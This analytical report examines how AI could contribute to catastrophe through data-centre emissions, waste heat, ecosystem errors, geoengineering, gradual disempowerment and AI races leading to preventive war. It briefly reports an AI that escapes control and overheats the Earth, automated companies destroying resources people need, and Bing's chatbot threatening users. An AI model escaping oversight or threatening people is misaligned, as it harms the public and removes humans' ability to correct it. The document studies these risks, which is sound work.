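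Meanwhile, clean power is growing faster than data centres' electricity use. Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a report from the energy think tank Ember, calculate that solar output alone rose by 636 TWh in 2025, more than all the world's data centres used that year. Low-carbon generation grew by 887 TWh and total demand by 849 TWh, so fossil fuel generation fell slightly, by 38 TWh.

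Data centres' electricity consumption rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, while fossil generation fell by 38 TWh. Without that rise, the same solar panels and wind turbines could have cut fossil generation by up to 108 TWh. It would be a mistake to treat the new data centres' electricity use as clean, because part of the new clean supply that went to running data centres could have replaced coal.

### One year's emissions in degrees

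Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity emitted a world average of 435 grams of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). At that rate, 485 billion kilowatt-hours produce about 0.21 billion tonnes. This agrees well with the IEA's *AI and climate change*, which estimates 0.18 billion tonnes for the smaller consumption of 2024. The 2024 figure was 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes the world emitted by burning fuel.

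Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted over time, and the relationship is close to a straight line, as the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) shows. The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Eighty20's *Carbon Overload* gives its best estimate as 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The warming from one year of all data centres is therefore:

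0.21 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 °C ≈ 0.0001 °C

Across the IPCC's likely range, the warming would be about 0.00006 to 0.00013 °C, with AI-focused data centres accounting for about a third of it. By comparison, people emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes of CO₂ between 1850 and 2019 and had warmed the planet by about 1.07 °C by the 2010s, according to the *Summary for Policymakers* of a later IPCC report.

The average of 435 grams per kilowatt-hour may be too low. If grids could have shut down coal plants without the demand from data centres, the right figure is closer to 1 kilogram. One year's emissions would then be 0.49 billion tonnes, and the warming 0.0002 °C. The IEA's estimate also leaves out backup generators. It counts only electricity used in data centres, so it excludes the manufacture of chips and the steel and cement in the buildings. Even if these omissions doubled the total again, the warming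 would be less than 0.0005 °C.

If emissions rise steadily from 0.21 billion tonnes in 2025 to the projected 0.35 billion in 2035, data centres will emit about 3 billion tonnes over the period and warm the planet by only about 0.0014 °C. The IEA concluded in 2025 that fears about AI speeding up climate change "appear overstated", as Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reported, and these figures support that conclusion.

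### The same emissions in money and lives

Even a ten-thousandth of a degree of warming affects everyone on Earth for centuries. Economists try to measure the damage with the social cost of carbon, the value today of all future damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In slides from 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave its new central estimate as $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, more than three times the $51 that American agencies had been using. The cost is higher for later emissions, and Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $210 for a tonne emitted in 2025.

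At that price, data centres' emissions in 2025 will do about $44 billion of damage. At this rate, the total would pass $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophic losses in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, in less than three years. AI-focused data centres account for about $15 billion of the 2025 figure. If their electricity consumption triples by 2030 as projected, and the grid gets cleaner at the rate the IEA forecasts, the total damage from their emissions alone will pass $100 billion in about five years.

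The dollar figure depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to the future. The EPA's central estimate discounts future damage at 2% a year. At 2.5%, the cost of a tonne emitted in 2025 falls to $130, and at 1.5% it rises to $360, so one year of data centre emissions could cause between $27 billion and $76 billion in damage. The true figure may be higher, since the EPA acknowledges that its estimates omit many kinds of climate damage.

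Deaths can be estimated in a similar way. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2021) added deaths from heat and cold to a standard economic model of the climate and calculated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, one year of emissions from data centres (0.21 billion tonnes) would cause nearly 48,000 deaths, about 17,000 of them due to AI-focused data centres.

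That estimate is very uncertain. In Bressler's main scenario, the planet warms by about 4 °C by 2100, well above what most analysts now expect. In a scenario with steep emissions cuts, each tonne causes about half as many deaths, because an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. Bressler also counted only deaths from temperature, leaving out those from floods, crop failures and wars.

At the higher ratio, about 4.4 billion tonnes of emissions would cause a million deaths, the other threshold for Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level. If data centres followed the IEA's projection and then emitted 0.35 billion tonnes a year, their total emissions would pass that amount in the late 2030s. At the lower ratio, their emissions would not be enough to cause a million deaths until the early 2050s.

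Emissions from the computing that AI uses can therefore reach a published threshold for catastrophe if the analyst adds up the harm from many years of emissions. Many ordinary industries would also qualify. An industry that emitted 50 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what data centres emit, would pass $100 billion in damage in about ten years. The damage is also more spread out than that of the other catastrophes on the list. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would hit particular companies and cities within days, whereas the EPA's method counts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide across the whole world and up to the year 2300. The deaths are just as real, but they are caused by climate change, to which AI contributes a small share.

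### How much growth a catastrophe would need

AI could cause a climate catastrophe by itself only if its emissions raised global temperature substantially. Half a degree is a reasonable standard because it is the gap between the Paris Agreement's two limits, 1.5 and 2 °C. The table shows what it would take for data centres to add that much warming, or either of two smaller amounts, over 50 years if electricity stayed as carbon-intensive as it was in 2025.

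| Warming added over 50 years | Average emissions per year | Multiple of 2025 emissions | Average electricity use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 °C | 0.44 billion tonnes | 2 | 1,000 TWh |
| 0.1 °C | 4.4 billion tonnes | 21 | 10,200 TWh |
| 0.5 °C | 22 billion tonnes | 105 | 51,000 TWh |

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. To add half a degree of warming, data centres would have to use nearly twice that much every year for 50 years, with electricity generated much as it is today. In the IEA's high-growth scenario for 2035, they use about a thirtieth of that annual amount. They could easily add the hundredth of a degree in the table's first row, which is worth avoiding, but few people would call it a catastrophe.

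Exponential growth could close the gap sooner than the table suggests. If data centres' consumption kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17% a year, it would reach 10,200 TWh in about 20 years and 51,000 TWh in about 30. If consumption by AI-focused data centres kept growing at 50% a year, it would reach 10,200 TWh in about ten years, but the IEA expects that growth to slow to about 25% a year between 2025 and 2030. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon do much of the world's work has some reason to doubt that growth will keep slowing after 2030.

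Physical limits make growth at these rates unlikely. Developers already wait about five years for a gas turbine and two to three for a transformer, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The carbon intensity of the world's electricity is also falling, and the IEA forecasts a drop from 435 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to 360 in 2030, or 3.7% a year. If it kept falling at that rate for 20 years, each kilowatt-hour would emit less than half as much as it does now. Emissions from computing would therefore be catastrophic by themselves only if computing grew about a hundredfold and most of the new power came from fossil fuels. Each condition is possible, but current construction plans are far from meeting both.

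### Tipping points

The calculation so far assumes the climate responds smoothly, so that each tonne does about as much harm as the one before. Parts of the climate may not behave that way. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which some part of the climate keeps changing even without further warming. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. If the world is close to a tipping point, a small amount of extra carbon dioxide might be enough to cross it.

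This reply is correct but limited. A small contribution to a very large risk can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse at some unknown level of warming, equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 2 °C. One year of data-centre emissions, which adds 0.0001 °C of warming, then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the collapse. If the collapse would eventually kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths.

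But the same is true of every other 0.21 billion tonnes, whether they come from steelworks, cars or cattle. The argument shows that all emissions are more dangerous than a smooth calculation implies, but not that AI's are especially dangerous. If the world reaches a tipping point, it will almost certainly do so with or without AI. Burning fuel worldwide emits as much carbon dioxide in just over two days as data centres do in a year, so a year of data centre emissions brings the tipping point forward by about two days.

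The argument becomes stronger if other emissions fall. In a world that had nearly stopped burning fossil fuels, one growing industry could determine whether temperatures peaked just below or just above a tipping point. The IEA notes that data centres are among the few sectors whose emissions are still rising to 2030, along with road transport and aviation. But data centres emit mostly through the electricity they buy, and a world that burned almost no fossil fuels would have a clean grid. Data centres with their own gas plants are the exception, since a plant built in 2028 could still be running in the 2050s.

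### Water, minerals and local pollution

Data centres also damage the environment in ways that carbon calculations don't cover. Many cool their servers by evaporating water, which can strain supplies in dry regions. Their chips, batteries and power equipment need metals whose mining can poison rivers and destroy habitats. Gas turbines and diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles that damage the lungs. Kauf counts 21 large American AI data centres under construction, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, so generating power onsite could expose many residents to this pollution.

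These harms can be serious, and some are fatal. For people who live nearby, they may matter more than a ten-thousandth of a degree of warming. But they mostly affect one river basin, mining district or city at a time, and a local authority can often prevent them by refusing a permit or requiring a different cooling system. A local authority cannot protect its area from carbon dioxide this way, because the gas does equal harm wherever it is emitted.

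## Environmental damage through growth, industry and AI-run intervention

Data centres are only one way AI could harm the environment. AI also changes how other industries operate, and it might one day run factories, whole markets or a scheme to cool the planet. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts to find out which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and identified ten. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, their briefing for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, names AI and climate change as the most transformative processes that could create or amplify other hazards, although the catalogue left out AI.

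Researchers have suggested at least five ways AI could damage the environment. The first is already under way, and the others are more speculative.

### Changes in other industries' emissions

AI could reduce emissions by much more than data centres add. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2035 AI could cut annual emissions from power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It expects all data centres to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that year, so the lowest estimate of the reduction is twice the highest estimate of data centre emissions.

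These figures come from rating low-carbon products on price, appeal and ease of access, judging how much AI would improve each rating by 2035, and converting the ratings into market shares using the history of similar technologies. In the power sector, AI would save 1.8 billion tonnes by helping grids make better use of wind and solar power. In cars, it would save 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly through shared journeys. The saving from food is the least certain, at 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes. It depends on AI helping to develop meat and dairy substitutes that people like, which would raise the substitutes' market share from 8–14% to 18–50%.

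The IEA estimates that existing AI applications would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if they spread widely through industry, transport and buildings. That is less than half of Stern's lowest figure, though the two estimates cover different sectors, and four times what the IEA expects data centres to emit that year in its central case. But the agency warns that nothing under way would ensure adoption this wide, and that the total effect could be marginal. A year later it found energy companies still struggling to adopt these tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

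Both figures are estimates of what AI could save, not forecasts of its net effect. Stern and colleagues say they left out rebound effects and any help AI gives to industries with high emissions, either of which could reverse the result.

### Rebound effects

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning demand that responds to price.

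Whether greater efficiency saves energy depends on how much demand rises in response. Suppose AI doubles the distance that vans can travel on a unit of energy, and energy is their only running cost, so the price of a delivery halves. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* and the elasticity of demand is *e*, energy use changes by a factor of *g* to the power (*e* − 1). For the vans, *g* is 2, so the factor is 2 to the power (*e* − 1).

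| Elasticity of demand | Change in deliveries | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | None |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

In the last row, greater efficiency increases total energy use, an outcome economists call backfire. Energy is usually only part of the cost, so the real effect on price and demand would be smaller. Economists have argued about how common backfire is. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) notes that some authors deny the rebound effect, especially in this strongest form, but considers it at least a reasonable hypothesis.

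AI computing may itself be an example of backfire, since its total electricity use has kept rising while each task takes far less energy. But people also used AI more because it had improved, and some of that extra use would have happened without the efficiency gains. In the 2010s, efficiency gains in data centres almost offset the growth in computing, so backfire is not inevitable.

Rebounds can also happen far from the original saving. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) note that a household that saves money on fuel may spend it on a flight, and a person whose robot does the chores may spend the free time shopping. They also count targeted advertising as a rebound, since AI that is better at matching products to buyers increases how much people buy. The evidence they cite is mixed. In research based on Google Maps data, AI-assisted navigation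 cut emissions by an average of 3.4%, but other work suggests that automating household and office tasks increases resource use overall.

### AI in oil and gas

AI can also make high-emission industries more productive. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, point out that oil companies can use AI to become more efficient, just as wind farms can. They cite an industry analysis which found that AI and other digital tools could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. They also mention deep-sea mining, where AI could make exploration cheaper and more successful.

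Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft supplied AI to help Exxon Mobil produce another 50,000 barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning a barrel emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes a year, or about 4% of what the world's data centres emitted in 2025. The net increase would be smaller, because the extra oil lowers the price and leads some producers elsewhere to pump less.

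Such effects could cancel the savings, as a rough calculation shows. Burning oil and gas emits about 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If the whole 10 to 20% cost reduction were passed on to consumers, and each 1% cut in price raised demand by 0.5%, oil and gas use would rise by 5 to 10%, adding 1 to 2 billion tonnes a year. The IEA's estimated saving of 1.4 billion tonnes is near the middle of that range.

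This calculation probably overstates the harm. Taxes, refining and transport make up much of what consumers pay, and producers may keep part of the cost saving as profit. AI also helps the same companies find and repair methane leaks. But even a smaller increase in oil and gas use could cancel the emissions savings from AI if, as the IEA fears, few companies adopt the tools that produce them.

Research cannot yet settle whether AI will help or harm the environment overall. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects, most published before 2025, and classified 82% as positive overall. But most of the studies looked at particular applications, many designed to help the environment, and 92% of these application studies were positive. Only 11% of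 the 523 looked at wider effects such as rebound, and barely half of those were positive. None explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens industries with high emissions.

Luccioni and colleagues consider "Is AI net positive or net negative for the climate?" an inadequate question, because the answer depends on markets, laws and habits that governments can change. They are right that no fixed answer exists, but for catastrophic risk the size of the effect matters more than its sign. If AI increased emissions by 5.4 billion tonnes a year for 50 years, matching the largest annual reduction in Stern's range, it would add about 0.12 °C of warming. That would be a serious harm, many times larger than that of data centres today, but well below the half a degree used as the standard for a catastrophe in the previous section.

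### Explosive growth and waste heat

AI would have a much larger effect if it made the whole economy grow far faster. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found projections of AI's effect on growth ranging from negligible to potentially unbounded. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. In theory, if AI and robots could do nearly all work, the economy could build more workers as fast as it builds machines. Those workers would produce more machines, and growth would no longer depend on the size of the human population.

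Such an economy could overheat the planet without emitting any carbon dioxide, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion, for example, turns into heat in its brakes, its tyres and the surrounding air. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson warned in *Long-Term Global Heating from Energy Usage* (2008) that this waste heat would eventually warm the Earth if energy use kept growing.

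Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres:

20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion m² ≈ 0.04 watts per m²

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.9 watts of heat per square metre, roughly 100 times the waste heat from today's energy use. So if energy use grew a hundredfold, waste heat would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the IPCC expects to cause about 3 °C of warming. By the same scaling, waste heat from 17 times today's energy use would eventually add half a degree.

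| Annual growth in energy use | Years until use is 17 times today's (0.5 °C) | Years until use is 100 times today's (3 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 125 | 200 |
| 10% | 30 | 48 |
| 30% | 11 | 18 |

If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, the warming it causes would become a problem in the 23rd century. At 30% a year, that would happen in less than two decades. The oceans would delay the full warming by decades after the energy use that caused it.

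The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy. Kauf presents IEA modelling in which an AI-driven increase in output does not raise energy demand in proportion. That modelling only runs to 2035, so it is a limited guide to an economy that doubles every three years. If output grew by 30% a year and energy use by 15%, the hundredfold increase in energy use would take 33 years instead of 18. Governments would have more time to respond, but the increase would still happen within a working lifetime.

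Construction time also limits growth. Mines, factories and power stations take years to plan and build, and the previous section described five-year waits for gas turbines. Robots might shorten these delays, but a hundredfold expansion would require enormous quantities of metal as well as labour. Growth could stop well before waste heat became dangerous.

The source of the energy matters even more. If fossil fuels kept their present share, the world would emit about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in nine years at 30% annual growth. That would be enough to warm the planet by half a degree, two years before waste heat could.

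Solar panels add little heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, though they add some where they cover bright sand. But the land they cover would be another environmental problem. In a sunny place, a square metre of panel produces about 50 watts on average over day and night, so producing 2,000 terawatts would take 40 million square kilometres of panels, an area a third larger than Africa. Putting them at sea or in orbit would spare the land, and industry in space could release its heat there too.

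Waste heat becomes the main problem only if explosive growth happens on Earth and runs largely on nuclear fission or fusion. Even then, governments could cap energy use or tax heat, and most of the heating would stop soon after the machines did, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Acting in time would be difficult, because energy use growing 30% a year would nearly quadruple during five years of treaty negotiations, and any country that limited its own industry would fall behind the others.

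### An economy that no longer needs people

Governments might also lose the ability to impose such limits. AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies hand management over to AI systems because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies then trade mainly with each other, in ways too fast and complex for people to follow. Although no company intends harm, together they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can no longer survive.

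Oxygen loss is the least plausible item on that list. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fuel uses roughly 36 billion tonnes a year. Even at 100 times that rate, it would take more than 80 years to remove a quarter of the oxygen, and fossil fuels would probably run out first. Farmland and fresh water would be much easier to lose, because automated industry would compete with people for land and for water to cool its machines.

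*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, suggests why nobody might stop this damage. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI took over most of this work, people would lose much of their leverage even if no AI system rebelled. For example, after smog killed thousands of Londoners in 1952, Parliament passed a Clean Air Act within four years. The dead included the factories' workers and customers and the politicians' voters. An economy whose workers and customers were mostly machines would have less reason to respond to such deaths.

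There are good objections to this argument. People would still own the companies at first, and owners need air and water too. A very rich economy could also keep the planet habitable for a tiny fraction of its output. People might use AI to monitor pollution and enforce the law more thoroughly than inspectors can today. The argument therefore depends on people losing the power to enforce limits before they recognise the danger, which is much harder to predict than the damage that would follow.

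This scenario fits better under loss of control than under environmental risk, even though people would die from ruined land and water. A useful test is whether people could still stop the damage after they noticed it. Damage they could stop would be ordinary pollution, perhaps on a huge scale, and taxes, limits and treaties could deal with it. Otherwise, environmental laws wouldn't help because nobody could enforce them. The safeguards that mattered would be those that kept people in charge of companies and governments.

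Under the same test, waste heat could belong to either category. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI system that has already escaped control and builds power plants and computers until the heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, which would count as a loss of control. The same overheating would be an environmental risk if governments racing each other knowingly let their industries cause it.

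### Cooling the planet

If carbon dioxide or waste heat warmed the planet too much, governments might try to cool it. The most discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft release particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Luccioni and colleagues note growing interest in using AI to predict how this would affect ecosystems and to avoid harmful side effects. Accurate forecasts would make the intervention safer, but wrong ones could add to the danger if governments trusted them enough to go ahead.

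In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2024) examine how aerosol injection might contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10 to 25% of the world's population together with the disruption of a critical system such as food production. They find many possible harms, including less rain in monsoon regions and, if governments chose the wrong particles, damage to the ozone layer. They think no known direct effect seems remotely capable of causing a catastrophe on that scale, particularly if the deployment is small, but they don't rule out an unforeseen tipping point.

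They worry most about what would happen if the injections stopped. The particles would hide the warming without removing the greenhouse gases that caused it. If a war or a severe solar storm grounded the aircraft, the hidden warming would return quickly, just as the world was trying to recover from that disaster. This effect is known as termination shock. Restarting the flights within several months would prevent it, so a short interruption would do little harm.

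AI could contribute to such a failure in two ways. The first is bad forecasts. Tang and Kemp argue that aerosol injection would push ecosystems into unprecedented states, and that climate models may be unable to capture rare tipping points. An AI model trained on past weather would have the same weakness, perhaps in a form harder to detect. If its forecasts had been accurate for years under ordinary conditions, officials might keep trusting them in conditions absent from its training data.

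The second way is through automation. A government might let an AI system decide how much material to release and where, because the calculations are complex and the weather keeps changing. A fault or a cyberattack could then cause too much cooling or stop the flights. The buffer should give people time to correct a sudden fault. A small bias that built up over years would be more dangerous, because natural variation in the weather could hide it. Both are speculative, since no government runs such a programme. Tang and Kemp argue that avoiding the worst risks of aerosol injection would take near-perfect governance for several decades, which would be very hard to achieve with or without AI.

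### Errors in managing ecosystems

AI already helps people manage farms, forests and fisheries. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), by Victor Galaz and colleagues, warns of dangers in these sectors, including failures that cascade from one system to another and a trade-off between efficiency and resilience. For instance, an AI system that chooses the most productive crop for every field might lead thousands of farms to plant the same variety. Average harvests would rise, but a single new disease could destroy most of the crop.

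People have made similar mistakes without AI. In the 1980s, Canadian scientists overestimated how many cod remained off Newfoundland, the government set quotas too high, and the stock collapsed. AI might make such errors rarer by using more data, but it might also make them larger if many countries relied on the same model, because one error would affect all their fisheries at once. Today, different scientists use different methods, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

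A disaster of this kind would probably affect one region or one type of food. It would become a global catastrophe only if several major crops or fisheries failed in the same few years and governments could not replace the lost food through stocks and trade. This is possible, especially if most farmers came to depend on a few AI systems, but there is little evidence on how likely it is.

### How much the routes depend on future AI

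The routes differ greatly in how capable AI would have to become.

| Route | AI required | What else a global catastrophe would take |
|---|---|---|
| Changed emissions in other industries | Existing systems | A harmful net effect several times larger than the savings in current estimates |
| Waste heat | Systems that can build and run nearly all industry | Nearly two decades of explosive growth on Earth, mostly on nuclear power, without effective limits |
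| An economy that no longer needs people | Systems that can replace most workers and managers | People losing the power to enforce environmental limits |
| Aerosol injection | Existing forecasting models, or an automated controller | A large deployment that goes badly wrong or stops for longer than several months |
| Ecosystem management | Existing systems, used much more widely | Errors in several major food sources at once, with too little in reserve |

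Waste heat and an economy without people are the two routes that could most clearly end in a global catastrophe, and both require AI that can do most human work. How likely they seem therefore depends mainly on beliefs about AI rather than the environment. Someone who expects such AI within 20 years has reason to take both seriously. But AI that capable would also bring other dangers, including war and a sudden loss of control, and some of those could arrive before the planet heated up.

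The other three routes deserve more attention from someone who doubts that AI will become so capable. In these, AI adds to existing problems, and governments already have many of the tools to deal with them. A carbon price would limit both data centre emissions and the use of AI to extract more oil. Rules on crop diversity would protect farms whether a person or a machine chose the seeds. For aerosol injection, the decision to deploy it would matter much more than the choice of forecasting software.

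## AI rivalry, shifts of power and preventive war

A race to develop AI could lead to catastrophe if hurried developers release unsafe systems or if a government that fears losing starts a war. *AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, states these claims separately, and either could be true without the other. Two companies in San Francisco can pressure each other into releasing a dangerous model without any prospect of war. A government might also attack a rival whose AI was safe, because a powerful system is a better weapon if it reliably obeys its owner.

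### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race could make AI less safe. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

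A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, the gaps in skill between teams tend to be wide, and skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

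Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, every team has chosen the same *s*, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its chance of disaster is now higher by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

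*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for sample values, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
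| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse. More rivals usually raise it too, since a team that is unlikely to win by playing safe gives up little by gambling. The risk is always lowest when nobody knows who is ahead. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take large risks to catch up. If they also know each other's, the leader only has to be fast enough to beat the runner-up, so it can be careful when it is far ahead but not when the race is close.

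Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it slightly safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that takes risks is unlikely to beat several others. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers knew almost nothing about their own position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now have a fair idea of who is ahead, because they publish benchmark scores and can use each other's released models, though they know less about what their rivals are testing in private.

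The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or *µ*. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. A team that underestimated the danger would probably take more shortcuts. The model also has teams choose separately, once, without negotiating. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that mergers and agreements could make the outcome safer.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. When the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, these could create conditions for rivals to cooperate. But the teams in the 2013 model still race even though any disaster would harm them all, so a shared danger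 is not enough by itself. Cooperation also depends on how large the rivals think the danger is and whether they can make a deal.

Evidence from real developers is limited compared with the theory. CAIS cites Microsoft, whose chief executive announced in 2023 that a race had begun, days before the company's Bing chatbot began threatening users. One case like this doesn't show that competition will lead to a disaster. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the American research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage argues that companies already cut corners and that the consequences will grow as their systems become more capable. If he is right, any resulting deaths would mostly be classified under misuse or loss of control.

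### Why a shift in power can lead to war

The argument that an AI race could cause a war draws on an older question about why states fight at all, when war destroys things they could have divided. The political scientist James Fearon examined this question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.6 from a war and the weaker one 0.2. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting.

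Such a deal can fail because states bluff about their strength, or because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several such problems, including preventive war. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but nothing will then force it to keep the promise. Its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

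An invented example with two periods shows when that happens. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both. The declining state would win today with probability 0.7, and a war costs it 0.1. War now is therefore worth:

2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow its rival will offer no more than the declining state could win by fighting. If AI has lowered that state's chance of winning by 0.4, to 0.3, a war tomorrow would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. Peace is then worth at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it the whole prize today.

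| Fall in the chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of war now | Greatest value of peace | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |

In the last row, the declining state would lose more than it gained by fighting tomorrow, so it would give up the prize and get 0. It still does better by keeping the peace today.

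At a cost of 0.1, the state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.3. No intelligence agency could reliably tell a coming fall of 0.2 from one of 0.4, especially for a technology that nobody has built. Historians cannot observe such numbers afterwards either. The example shows how an AI race could cause a war between two rational governments, but not how likely that is.

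AI might also change the losses a state would expect from fighting a war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, argues that leaders might use AGI more readily than nuclear weapons because it could attack chosen systems precisely and secretly. If AGI reduced those losses, the declining state in the example could move from the last row of the table to the first without any change in the balance of power.

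A rising state could reassure its rival by limiting its growth in a way the rival could check. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes need special facilities that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. The cartel would help less if the rival feared the economic growth that civilian AI might bring, because a richer state can buy more weapons later.

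### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Powell's argument applies only if the expected shift in power is large. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it could be. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all military research. It might produce a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear weapons usable. Or it might find every nuclear submarine and stop every missile, which would give the state that owned it what they call a strategic monopoly. They compare that state's advantage to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

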